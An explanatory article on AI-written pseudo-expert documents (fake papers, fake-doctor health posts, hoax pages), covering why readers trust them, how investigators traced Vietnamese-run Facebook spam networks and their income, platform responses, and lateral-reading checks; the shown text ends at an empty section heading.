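# AI-written pseudo-expert documents on social platforms: how to trace, test and counter them

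## What a pseudo-expert document is

A pseudo-expert document is a text that borrows the form of expert work, such as a research paper, a report or a doctor's advice, without the expertise or evidence that the form implies. Such texts are older than computers, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made them quick and nearly free to produce. Social platforms give anyone who posts one a chance at a large audience. Some reach readers through engagement-driven pages, which are accounts whose owners try to make money from reactions, comments and clicks.

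A pseudo-expert document offers its readers the reputation of an expert without the expertise. Telling the two apart is an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having the reputation of one. On his account, an expert holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a field and has the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes authority from expertise, since a person can have either without the other.

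### Four common forms

The research paper is the most elaborate form. It has an abstract, a methods section and numbered references. It often also has a DOI, a permanent identifier that shows someone registered the document but not that anyone reviewed it. Its author may have posted it to a repository such as Zenodo, where anyone can upload a file. In 2025, a paper disputing mainstream climate science circulated in this form, with the chatbot Grok 3 as its first author.

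A "leaked" internal report imitates a company's or agency's private paperwork, with confidentiality notices, project names and numbered sections. Its supposed secrecy explains in advance why no other source confirms the contents. A hoax about a food-delivery company relied on such a document.

The expert article is shorter and leans on its byline: a cardiologist explains a new risk, or a former engineer explains a failure. Sometimes a language model has invented the expert along with the article, and the name then belongs to a ghost author. (The phrase has an older sense, a real writer who gets no credit, which is a different matter.)

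Health guides give directions that a reader can act on the same day. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, includes a cancer poster made with GPT Image 2 that recommends replacing hospital treatment with a home regimen. The poster carries hospital branding and a physician's endorsement. Another test image is a water-contamination notice from a fictional national health authority, with a seal, signature and district map. These are laboratory examples, so they don't show how often such images circulate, but they do show that making one no longer requires a designer.

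### Where the boundary runs

Under this definition, a document is pseudo-expert if the work its form implies was not done, even if a person wrote it and everything in it is true.

That definition excludes honest AI-assisted writing. A biologist who ran the experiment and then had a chatbot draft the paper has the evidence that a paper implies. Many researchers now work this way. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and found that researchers posted more of them after they began to use language models. The rise was largest, up to about 89%, among scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably write English as a second language. It was between 24% and 46% for scholars with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.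 The study cannot show that language models caused the rise, but the results fit the idea that these models remove a language barrier for people who have something to report.

In AI-edited work, a person writes the draft, but the AI's edits can change its meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave language models human essays from 2021 and asked them to correct only the grammar. The models still changed the meaning significantly. An author who doesn't reread the edited version may therefore put her name to a claim she never made.

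Expert work that contains AI errors is also a separate case. A toxicologist's report with one invented reference is a faulty report, which she can correct because she did the analysis. If she never did the analysis and only lent her name to a chatbot's text, the document is pseudo-expert even though her credentials are real. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell which has happened.

### The cues that earn a stranger's trust

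Readers who cannot judge the substance of a text have to rely on other evidence. Goldman lists five kinds that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each one offers, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A document can fake the first three with jargon and technical argument, a reference list that suggests other researchers agree, and a title and affiliation under the headline. Readers have to search outside the document for the last two.

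An author's credentials seem to affect credibility less than one might expect. Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*, showed German-speaking readers a ChatGPT-written text which claimed that nature-based measures alone could prevent natural disasters. Some readers were told that the author had a long academic career in the subject, others that the author only had a personal interest after a flood at home. In the first study, with 203 participants, the academic's version scored 4.85 for credibility on a seven-point scale and the amateur's 4.47. A repeat with 182 people of more varied age and education found no difference. Even the amateur's version scored fairly well, so most of the credibility came from the text itself.

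The evidence on references is firmer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate the answers, which came with no citations, one or five. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had drawn the links at random from other people's questions, although relevant links raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. They knew they were rating a chatbot's short answers, so the effect may differ in size for a long paper on Facebook, but readers there probably also count a reference as support without opening it.

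Jargon can raise or lower a document's credibility. Kusumegi and colleagues cite earlier work in which papers with clear but complex language struck readers as stronger and drew more citations. Lay readers can react the other way. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* reports a small experiment in which they rated an easy text's author as more credible than a difficult text's author (4.33 against 3.49), but only when the text agreed with what they already believed. A forger therefore has reason to pair a dense paper, which few will read, with a simple caption.

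In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra words did not improve accuracy.

### Why length and detail once counted as evidence

This habit made sense when forty pages of methods, tables and charts took weeks to produce, and someone ignorant of the subject would have struggled to produce them at all. Economists call such a document a costly signal, after Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which a credential is informative because able people can acquire it more easily than others.

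In the simplest version, let *B* be what an author gains when readers take a document seriously, *c*<sub>E</sub> the effort an expert needs to write it, and *c*<sub>N</sub> the effort needed by someone who knows nothing of the field. As long as *c*<sub>E</sub> < *B* < *c*<sub>N</sub>, only the expert finds the document worth writing, so a reader can infer expertise from its existence. A language model lowers *c*<sub>N</sub> toward zero. Once *c*<sub>N</sub> falls below *B*, both kinds of author write, and readers can no longer make that inference, even though the documents look the same as before.

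*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) documents this on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for jobs with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut did, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting successful completion. In a simulation of the same market with no written signals, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Readers of a social feed are unlikely to adjust as fast as these employers, who have money at stake and see many applications.

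Scientific writing shows a related change. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each preprint's prose by sentence length and syllables per word, and used later publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough proxy for quality. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in preprints without signs of AI use, but a lower chance in preprints with them. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The study's detection method misses authors who heavily rework a model's draft, and its data end in June 2024, before the release of stronger recent models.

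### Earlier imitations

People had found ways to appear expert without acquiring expertise before language models existed. Pseudoscience has long gained belief by looking like science and so taking on some of its standing, as *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind's Communication Evaluation Mechanisms* describes. Content farms, which mass-produce cheap articles for advertising income, paid freelancers small sums to write how-to and health pages on whatever people were searching for. Predatory journals charged authors a fee to publish papers that looked peer-reviewed but had been checked little or not at all. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon, working for the magazine *Science*, sent versions of a deliberately flawed cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it.

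Computer-generated papers came earlier still. In 2005 three MIT students released SCIgen, a program that filled sentence templates with computer-science jargon, and a conference accepted one of its papers. A specialist could see within a paragraph that a SCIgen paper was nonsense. Content farms had to pay writers, and predatory journals needed someone to supply a manuscript, but language models removed most of these limits at once.

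### How a language model writes one

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. If someone asks for a clinical trial report, the model writes a sample size, p-values and a paragraph on limitations, because published trials contain them. This procedure doesn't require that a trial took place, and a false sentence in the right vocabulary can be just as probable as a true one. The model's internal probabilities contain some information about which answers are likely to be right, but its ordinary prose does not convey it. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong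 ones.

Martin Májovský, a neurosurgeon in Prague, gave an early demonstration in *Artificial Intelligence Can Generate Fraudulent but Authentic-Looking Scientific Medical Articles* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2023). He asked ChatGPT to suggest a trial that the journal *PLOS Medicine* might accept, and it proposed deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression. He then asked for the article section by section, with prompts no more expert than "make this section longer". Although there were no patients, after about an hour he had a 1,992-word article with 17 citations, tables and a data sheet, from which he drew a chart in Excel.

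Three specialists then reviewed the article. The neurosurgeon found "a high level of technical proficiency and authenticity" but noted that it lacked a trial registration and an ethics approval number. The psychiatrist thought that a trial of that size and design could count as groundbreaking, but objected that the article never defined treatment-resistant depression and neglected side effects. The statistician noticed that the averages in one table did not match those in the results section. The references were the weakest part. Nine were correct, four did not exist, two were real but irrelevant to the point they were cited for, one had a wrong DOI and one was a duplicate. The experiment did not put the article before unsuspecting readers, so it is evidence of how easy it was to produce a fake in 2023, but not of how many people would have believed it.

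Several of those weaknesses came from the model of the time, which could handle only a limited amount of text at once, had no information from after September 2021 and could not draw. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes how AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now produce fluent argument, clean figures and properly formatted references by default, regardless of the depth of the underlying work. Reviewers used to be able to infer something about the effort behind a draft from its roughness, but now they largely can't. Missing ethics numbers and mismatched tables are still worth looking for, but finding none is much weaker evidence of careful work than it used to be.

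### Machine-written does not mean wrong

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, posted a five-page mathematics paper under the byline "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (a rule that transforms the vectors of a space) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace, so the answer is no. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it, and worked with Claude on the presentation.

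This paper is very short and its author is a chatbot, which would usually be reasons for a reader to worry. Its authority comes from checks on a version that Anthropic released in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. For Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), outsiders rebuilt that version on their own machine and ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. A proof checker cannot establish whether the formal statement is the question that mathematicians had in mind, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras cautions, so the auditors also examined the statement and confirmed that it matches the original problem.

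Judging by credentials would have been misleading here. In 2013 two specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced a proof of the opposite answer, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Per Enflo, an expert who had solved the corresponding problem for the wider class of Banach spaces, posted a paper in 2023 that also reached the opposite answer.

Good prose is not a requirement either. In August 2026 the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, an old question in geometry. The paper was written using Claude and runs to nearly 100 pages. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described it to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written", a criticism of the exposition, not the mathematics.

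None of this makes a chatbot an expert whose word is enough. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) follows the sociologists Collins and Evans, who hold that expertise takes both accomplishment and recognition by others, and argues that solving problems does not by itself make an AI system an expert. The invariant subspace paper does not depend on the AI having that status, because it names its author truthfully and includes a proof that others can check. The cancer poster from *FVH-Bench* carries a hospital's branding and a doctor's endorsement, though no hospital or doctor gave either. Even if some of its advice were sound, patients would be trusting a physician who had never seen it.

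## Tracing the page that posted it and how the page earns money

The cancer poster in *FVH-Bench* came from a laboratory test, but similar advice circulates on Facebook under the names of doctors who do not exist. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, documents 232 accounts that post supposed health advice in English and Spanish and have more than 81.5 million followers in total. On 37 of these accounts, an AI-generated figure, often in a white coat or with a stethoscope, plays the doctor who owns the account.

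Finding out who runs an account is often quicker than checking a claim it posts, such as that fruit starves cancer cells. A language model can rewrite the text in seconds, but the page that posts it has a creation date, former names, administrators and links, and the links usually lead to a place where someone makes money. These details help a reader judge whether anyone with relevant knowledge stands behind the claim and what the page gains from an audience. They don't show whether the claim is true, since a spam page can copy an accurate article.

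### A network aimed at Belgium and the Netherlands

In November 2026 the American fact-checking site Lead Stories published a joint investigation with the Belgian public broadcaster VRT, the Dutch investigative program Pointer and Nieuwscheckers, a fact-checking project at Leiden University. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) introduces the investigation, which found more than 750 Facebook pages, run from Vietnam, that posed as Dutch and Belgian fan pages or news outlets.

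*Vietnamese nepnieuwsfabrieken verklaren 70 BN'ers onterecht dood op Facebook*, by Vermanen, Druijf and colleagues for Pointer, reports 756 pages and at least 931,000 posts in two years, or more than 1,200 a day. Most posts were AI-generated or translated stories about celebrities, television and politics. Some falsely announced the deaths of at least 70 Dutch and 20 Flemish celebrities, including King Willem-Alexander, the football coach Louis van Gaal and the cyclist Eddy Merckx. The journalists traced at least half of the pages to BeeUp, a company in Hanoi, whose head then agreed to an interview on camera.

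Few of these posts were pseudo-expert documents, because a false death notice doesn't imitate expert work. The network is still the best example for learning the method, which works the same way on a page run under the name of an invented cardiologist.

### Page history and administrator location

Facebook has a "Page transparency" panel that anyone can open from a page's profile. It shows when the page was created, its former names and the countries its administrators work from.

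For *Polarisatie als verdienmodel* ("Polarization as a business model"), the Amsterdam research foundation Justice for Prosperity used the panel to study 251 suspicious Dutch-language pages over one week in 2026. These probably overlap with Pointer's 756. One page, "Nieuws & Verhalen" ("News & Stories"), was originally called "Xtylo jam shahrukh 6691". The researchers used creation dates and name changes to estimate when each page turned to a Dutch audience, and counted 50 new Dutch pages in 2024 and 142 in 2025. On 85% of the pages, at least one administrator was abroad, most often in Vietnam.

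A foreign administrator is a stronger warning sign on some pages than on others. *Foreign-linked disinformation page targets NZ politics* (Lee, 2026) describes Northern Ocean, a page that promises real-time breaking news about New Zealand but has administrators in Vietnam. An honest newsroom is unlikely to work that way, whereas a fan page for an international pop star could have volunteers anywhere. The panel lists only the administrators' countries, so it does not show who they are or whom they work for.

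A local administrator is also weak evidence that a page is trustworthy. Justice for Prosperity traced 21 of the Dutch pages, with more than 620,000 followers, to a young couple working from their home in Groningen, in the Netherlands.

A page's history also includes its old posts. The researchers collected 10,171 posts from one of the Groningen pages, covering October 2023 to February 2026. It began as a humor and lifestyle page with no political posts. By October 2025, the month of a Dutch general election, more than half of its posts were political or polarizing. A health page may well have a similar past, such as a year of recipes or pet photographs before its first post claiming a cancer cure.

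Page histories can also mislead, because people buy and sell pages. ISD's *Conspiracy Clickbait* (2022), a case study of Vietnamese-linked pages that posted about the QAnon conspiracy theory, describes a lucrative black market in secondhand Facebook pages and groups. A page that was a real gardening club for five years may have been sold last month, so an old creation date is weak evidence of who owns a page now. A sudden change of name, language and subject is a reason to suspect a sale.

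### Repeated templates across pages

The investigator next looks for the same story on other pages by copying a distinctive sentence, removing the celebrity's or politician's name and searching for the rest. An image search can also work, since operators often reuse pictures after rewording the caption.

*Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of evidence to 340 pages, mostly run from Vietnam, that targeted Canada, the United States, Britain and other parts of Europe. The operators created and renamed pages in synchronized batches and reused one story template with different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. Of 5,894 posts on the pages aimed at Canadians, 54% were false or unsupported. A typical one attached an invented quotation or statistic to a real topic, as many fake expert articles do.

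Pages reuse the same templates for different subjects. AFP found identical posts about Australian politics on Facebook accounts that were supposedly about swimming and tennis. One post claimed that the right-wing politician Pauline Hanson had filed a $12 million lawsuit against the governing Labor Party. In the United States, a page called Daydream Beat invented a highway crash involving the musician Micky Dolenz, including his first words to the rescuers. Lead Stories' *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities* (2025) links that page to another, Country Roots Revival.

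Shared text is good evidence that two pages have a common source, but weak evidence that they have a common owner, because spammers steal successful stories from one another. Similar page names are weaker evidence still. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* compares a network of scam pages in Canada with a much larger global one and cautions that their naming conventions do not conclusively link them. A search that finds no match doesn't prove that a page is unconnected to others, because an operator can use a language model to rewrite a story as many times as they want. Justice for Prosperity looked for rewritten versions of the same story as well as copied text.

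### Where the links lead

Most posts in these networks stop partway through a story and end with a line such as "read more in the comments". The first comment links to a website full of advertisements. That link is usually the most useful thing on the page for an investigator because it can connect pages run by the same operator. An operator can give thirty pages different names and designs, but giving each page its own website would mean building and maintaining thirty sites.

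Justice for Prosperity sorted 203 seemingly independent pages by the site they linked to and found 15 groups. Thirty pages linked to primeanglenews.com, and 14 others linked to vietwedding.net, which carried Dutch news despite its name. Article URLs contained Vietnamese-looking names, such as "thanhtam" and "ngocanh", which the researchers took to be the accounts of the people who posted the articles. Several sites also tagged incoming traffic with campaign codes that contained similar names.

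The foundation concludes that each group very probably has one owner. That is the most likely explanation, but a website could also pay independent promoters for the visitors they send. It would then need to track who sent each visitor, so campaign codes containing personal names fit this arrangement about as well as they fit a company with employees. Pages that link to the same website share a commercial interest, but establishing that they have the same owner takes further evidence.

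The investigator also has to check that they are seeing what ordinary readers see. Several domains in the Canadian scam network showed fake news only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses, so a fact-checker in Madrid would have seen only harmless material. Asking someone in the target country for a screenshot helps, as does saving a copy at once, because operators can change or delete a page within minutes.

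### Owners and advertising accounts

A website normally has a domain registration, a hosting company and, if it carries advertising, an account that receives the income. Domain records once gave an owner's name and address, but privacy services now hide many of these. Hosting details often don't identify the owner either. In the Canadian scam case, 11 of 14 domains appeared to be in California because their traffic passed through Cloudflare, an American company that sits between many websites and their visitors. That location doesn't show where the owners live. Nearly 40% of the network's advertisers disclosed no location.

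Advertising accounts are harder to disguise. A site that shows Google's ads has a publisher number in its page source, which anyone can view. Many sites also publish a file called ads.txt, which lists the companies allowed to sell their advertising space and marks each account as direct or as a reseller's. If two unrelated-looking sites use the same direct account, the money for both goes to the same place. However, some firms manage advertising for hundreds of unconnected websites under a single number, so an investigator should first check whether the account belongs to such a firm. Justice for Prosperity recorded the advertising accounts, registrations and hosting of all 67 domains that its pages linked to, but did not use these records in its final analysis.

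In the Groningen case, ordinary business records led to the couple because they had registered the pages and websites through a holding company. They replied that their sites offered accessible content to a broad audience, used automation as many online media do, and had no intention of spreading disinformation or polarizing anyone.

Phương Linh (2026), in *Bí ẩn 'Hupchao'* ("The mystery of 'Hupchao'"), reported that the username "Hupchao" helped investigators find BeeUp, a Hanoi company with 1,700 pages and 10 million followers, whose stories had caused a stir in Sweden. Hupchao is the nickname of BeeUp's chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung. A username is only a lead, since two people can choose the same one and anyone can imitate another person's, but in this case the owner later confirmed the connection himself.

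Ngo had not answered earlier questions from journalists in several countries, but Pointer reached him through the Vietnamese journalist Vo Kieu "Bao" Uyen. He said about 25 people worked at BeeUp and each made posts for three or four countries, mostly in Europe, which he called fairly easy to exploit. Other countries, he said, brought in too little money. He acknowledged that his employees published fake news and said nobody checked the posts.

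This interview is the strongest evidence in the case, but the staff size is Ngo's own figure and his admission covers only BeeUp. That leaves up to half of the 756 pages with Vietnamese administrators but no publicly identified company behind them.

### What the page finally sells

The last step in tracing a page is to find how it earns money. The Dutch and Canadian networks earn it from advertising on the linked websites. The health accounts in Maldita.es' investigation sell things.

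These pages lead viewers to a sale in a few steps. A profile called Dr Alejandro Gómez posted a video, viewed more than 19,000 times, about four fruits that supposedly starve cancer cells. Google's chatbot Gemini found a Google watermark in the video, so it was made with Google's AI tools. The page offered an e-book to viewers who commented "NATURAL". Many did, and one thanked the doctor for his advice. Each comment is engagement that can spread the post further, and it also identifies someone willing to act on the post.

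Other accounts linked to guides, books and supplements. One English-language and one Spanish-language account sent readers to the same Amazon product, a €29.59 supplement said to support "adaptability, energy and concentration". The accounts may share an owner, or two unrelated people may be promoting the supplement for a commission. Amazon's referral links normally contain a tag that identifies the account to be paid, so matching tags would point to one recipient.

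This last step is the most informative for judging a pseudo-expert document. Goldman's list of evidence includes an expert's interests, and a supplement link under a doctor's warning reveals a good deal about those interests. The link does not prove the warning false, since real doctors also sell books. But all 29 Spanish-language accounts with a doctor as their avatar had published misinformation about illnesses, and 41% had published unsupported claims about cancer.

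### The sources of income

The four investigations overlap in method but describe somewhat different businesses.

| Investigation | Accounts | Output and audience | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermanen and colleagues | 756 | 931,000 posts in two years; 8.7 million followers, many of them fake | Ads on linked websites |
| Lavigne and colleagues | 340 | 355,296 posts since 2025; median of 11,000 followers per page | Ads on linked websites |
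| Justice for Prosperity | 251 | 15,526 posts in one week | Ads on linked websites |
| Maldita.es | 232 | 81.5 million followers | Supplements, guides and books |

Follower totals are the least reliable figures here, because BeeUp used fake followers to make its pages look credible and one person who follows ten pages counts ten times.

*Website advertising* works through automatic auctions. When a reader opens an article, the site offers its ad spaces on an exchange, advertisers' software bids for them, and the winner's ad appears. The site receives part of the price. Because advertisers bid for a type of reader, they may never learn which site ran the ad. Lavigne and colleagues found that Canadian companies and public-sector organizations were inadvertently paying for fabricated news this way, through Google's advertising systems and other exchanges.

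*Platform payments* come from the social network. Facebook and YouTube pay some account holders a bonus or a share of advertising income, based on how their posts or videos perform. Thomas, in *Hoe een Nederlands netwerk anoniem rijk wordt met AI-video's vol misleiding*, reports that an anonymous Dutch network has made hundreds of thousands of euros from misleading AI videos on YouTube. An outsider can read a website's advertising code, but normally cannot see whether Facebook pays a particular page. This may explain why sources disagree about how the Vietnamese network earns money. de Kanttekening's *Vietnamese bedrijven overspoelen Facebook met radicaal-rechts nepnieuws over Nederland* (2026) attributes the income to advertisements on Facebook, whereas Pointer attributes it to advertisements on the linked sites. Pointer's account is safer to rely on because Pointer took part in the investigation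 and describes the links in detail, though a page could earn money both ways.

*Referral fees* are commissions that a shop pays when a customer arrives through a tagged link and buys something. The page's operator never handles the product, so they pay nothing if the customer returns it or falls ill. *Product sales* let the seller keep more of the price, but a supplement takes more work because someone has to manufacture and ship it. An e-book takes hardly any work, since the language model that wrote the posts can also write the book, and each further copy costs nothing.

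Operators can also make money by selling a page along with its audience. ISD thought the QAnon pages it studied were probably gathering real American users for this purpose. Such a page need not earn anything while it is growing, so the absence of a shop or advertisements does not show that it is harmless.

### How little a post has to earn

Justice for Prosperity points out that outsiders cannot establish these pages' exact earnings without access to the advertising auctions. A rough sum still shows how low the bar is. If a company spends *C* a month, publishes *n* posts and earns *r* from each visit to its websites, it breaks even when the average post brings in

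*v* = *C* / (*n* × *r*) visits.

Pointer supplies the number of posts and the size of BeeUp's staff. The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible:

- BeeUp published half of the 931,000 posts, or about 19,400 a month, because it ran at least half of the pages.
- An employee costs €600 a month including overheads, so 25 employees cost €15,000.
- The Dutch-language pages account for a third of that, €5,000, because each employee covers three or four countries.
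- A visit earns half a cent, or €5 per thousand visits.

On these figures, a post costs about 26 cents to produce and needs roughly 52 visits to earn that back. If advertisers pay only €1 per thousand visits, it needs about 258, and at €10 it needs 26. The network's posts averaged 29 reactions and nearly 10 comments each. This suggests that a post can make money without being very popular, but it doesn't prove that the average post did, because reactions are not visits and some may have come from fake accounts.

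An old-style content farm that paid a freelancer €10 for an article would have needed 2,000 visits to recover the fee at the same advertising rate. The gap helps explain how a company of 25 people can afford to publish hundreds of posts a day in Dutch alone, even if only a few of them do well.

Assuming each visit earns half a cent from advertising, one sale of the supplement at €29.59 brings in as much as about 5,900 visits. A referral fee on that sale, assumed to be 5%, would equal the advertising income from about 300 visits. A fake doctor with a small but trusting audience can therefore earn as much as a gossip page with a large one, and has more reason to cultivate that trust.

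### Money or politics

De Kanttekening, citing the Nieuwscheckers part of the investigation, reports that more than 40,000 of the Vietnamese posts since late 2025 were misleading or invented stories about Dutch politics. They flattered right-wing politicians such as Geert Wilders and attacked left-wing politicians and migrants. Someone who saw only these posts might suspect a political campaign, perhaps by a foreign government. Commenting on the Australian pages, Jeannie Paterson, an AI ethics specialist at the University of Melbourne, told AFP that disinformation often aims to destabilize communities, not to help a particular party.

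The evidence about earnings suggests a financial motive. BeeUp chooses which countries to target by how much revenue they bring in, and the network that targeted Canada used the same templates for politicians on opposite sides. In the Dutch sample, posts about asylum and politics drew more than 40 comments on average, while posts about show business drew fewer than eight. The Groningen page's posts on political subjects got 3.4 times its usual interaction, and its posts about Islam and religion got 4.3 times. The page reposted more than 2,300 of its posts word for word, apparently choosing those that had done well before.

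This may also explain why the posts are so one-sided. Justice for Prosperity classified about 88% of the clearly political posts as right-leaning. In the comments under right-leaning posts, 78% of readers agreed and 4% objected, while the rare left-leaning posts got support in only 15% of cases. An operator with no political opinions would soon learn to write right-leaning posts. The figures come from an AI model's classification, which the researchers checked against hand-labeled samples. They describe these networks and not Dutch Facebook as a whole, because the researchers selected pages they found suspicious.

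It is hard to prove that a page's only motive is commercial. A political client could pay a company like BeeUp for a batch of posts, and outsiders would be unable to tell them from the rest. Justice for Prosperity found no sign of a state behind the pages it investigated and says money appears to be the sole motive. There is little reason to suspect another motive when a fake medical account has a shop attached.

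### What platforms do about such pages

Meta, which owns Facebook, has rules against much of this. In April 2025 it announced that accounts behind spam networks would lose their eligibility for payments and might reach fewer people. In July 2025 it added penalties for accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's material. Those penalties suit an older kind of spam that copied existing posts, but a language model can write a new version of a story for every page or invent a death notice without copying one.

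Meta's payment rules also cover only the money that Meta pays. A network that earns its money from website advertising loses little when Facebook cuts off its bonuses. It would lose much more if Facebook showed its posts to fewer people, because every visit to its website starts with someone seeing a post.

Removing pages works only if they are slow or expensive to replace, and they seem to be neither. In the Canadian scam case, the number of known pages grew from just over 40 to 83 within a week, although better detection may explain some of that growth. A banned operator can rename a dormant page or buy a secondhand one. Removing the administrators' accounts and all the pages they manage probably does more damage than removing pages one at a time.

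Meta has meanwhile loosened other controls. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers, starting in the United States, and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Lead Stories cites an August 2025 report in the newsletter Indicator that celebrity hoax pages were thriving under the looser moderation. Justice for Prosperity found no sign that administrators or Facebook moderated the 251 pages it studied. A comment calling for the extermination of "vermin" was still up, with 133 likes, under an invented story about asylum seekers harassing women joggers. These observations are consistent with weaker moderation helping the networks grow, but they cannot separate its effect from that of cheaper AI, which arrived in the same years.

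Google has more direct leverage over the websites. In November 2016, it barred sites that misrepresent themselves from its advertising network, after reports that teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles were earning money from invented stories about the American election. Ten years later, Lavigne and colleagues found that Google's systems were paying the same kind of site. The rule existed throughout, so the weakness is in enforcement. A new domain costs a few euros, and the account behind a site keeps earning at least until someone notices the site.

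The foundation Justice for Prosperity asks Dutch politicians to press the European Commission to enforce the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate. It also wants governments to put pressure on advertising networks such as Google's AdSense. For operators inside the Netherlands, it suggests using consumer law, since a business that presents an advertising site as a news outlet and hides its own identity may be engaging in an unfair commercial practice. That could work against a couple in Groningen, but a company in Hanoi is largely out of a Dutch regulator's reach.

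Cutting off the money might reduce the output, but the evidence for this is indirect. The Dutch and Canadian investigations observed the networks while the income was flowing, so they don't show how much output would remain without it. BeeUp avoids countries that earn too little, which suggests that it would also drop the Netherlands if Dutch readers stopped bringing in enough. But a post costs only 26 cents, so advertising income would have to fall a long way before that happened, and operators who lost it could turn to referral fees and e-books, as the fake doctors already have.

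## Checking the author, the journal and the references

In January 2026 US Border Patrol agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse, on a street in Minneapolis. A story soon appeared that his hospital had fired him three months earlier for misconduct toward patients. It spread mainly on Facebook, according to Snopes (2026), and its source was a Dr. Elena Vasquez, executive director of Lakeshore Medical Center.

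The Lead Stories article *Fact Check* (Malashenko, 2026) traces the story to a website that gets its readers through Facebook pages run from Vietnam. Pretti had worked at the Minneapolis VA Medical Center, a hospital for veterans, and his nursing license showed no sign of disciplinary action. Google Maps lists no Lakeshore Medical Center in Minnesota. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports, citing the Snopes check, that Dr. Vasquez does not exist.

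A reader who knew nothing about Pretti could have caught this by searching for the hospital. Starting with the quickest checks makes sense, because a clear failure can make the rest unnecessary. The usual order is the author, the institution, the journal, the DOI and then the references. Looking up a name takes a minute or two, while reading forty cited papers can take days.

### Lateral reading

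Most of these checks require looking outside the document. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched professional fact-checkers evaluate unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers soon opened new browser tabs to see what others said about each site, a practice Wineburg and McGrew called lateral reading. College students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its appearance, its domain name and whether it had an abstract and references. A language model can now supply all of these except the domain name.

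Fact-checkers also look through the search results before clicking one. This matters with a viral document, because the top results may be copies of it.

People can learn lateral reading, at least for a while. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students who learned it in a civics course with 94 who took the ordinary course from the same instructors. Those who had learned it were more likely to read laterally afterward and to judge correctly whether online information was trustworthy.

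*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of four ways to teach source evaluation, with 17,120 participants. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for all four together. Its lead is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. Results also varied so much that a new lateral-reading course could plausibly have a large benefit, no effect or a slightly negative one. Across the four approaches, training changed how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29).

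The effect may also fade. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomized trial of 2,666 German adults, in which a lateral-reading lesson slightly improved participants' ability to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. Two weeks later the control group had improved too, and there was no longer a detectable difference between the groups.

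Whether people check a source depends partly on motivation. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, paying people for correct answers helped even when the posts rested on technical reports that most participants could not evaluate directly. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for librarians, accepts that lateral reading can work but argues that it relies on readers overcoming habit and bias each time they see a post. Someone scrolling through Facebook usually has no reason to make that effort, unlike a reporter checking a document for work.

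### The author and the institution

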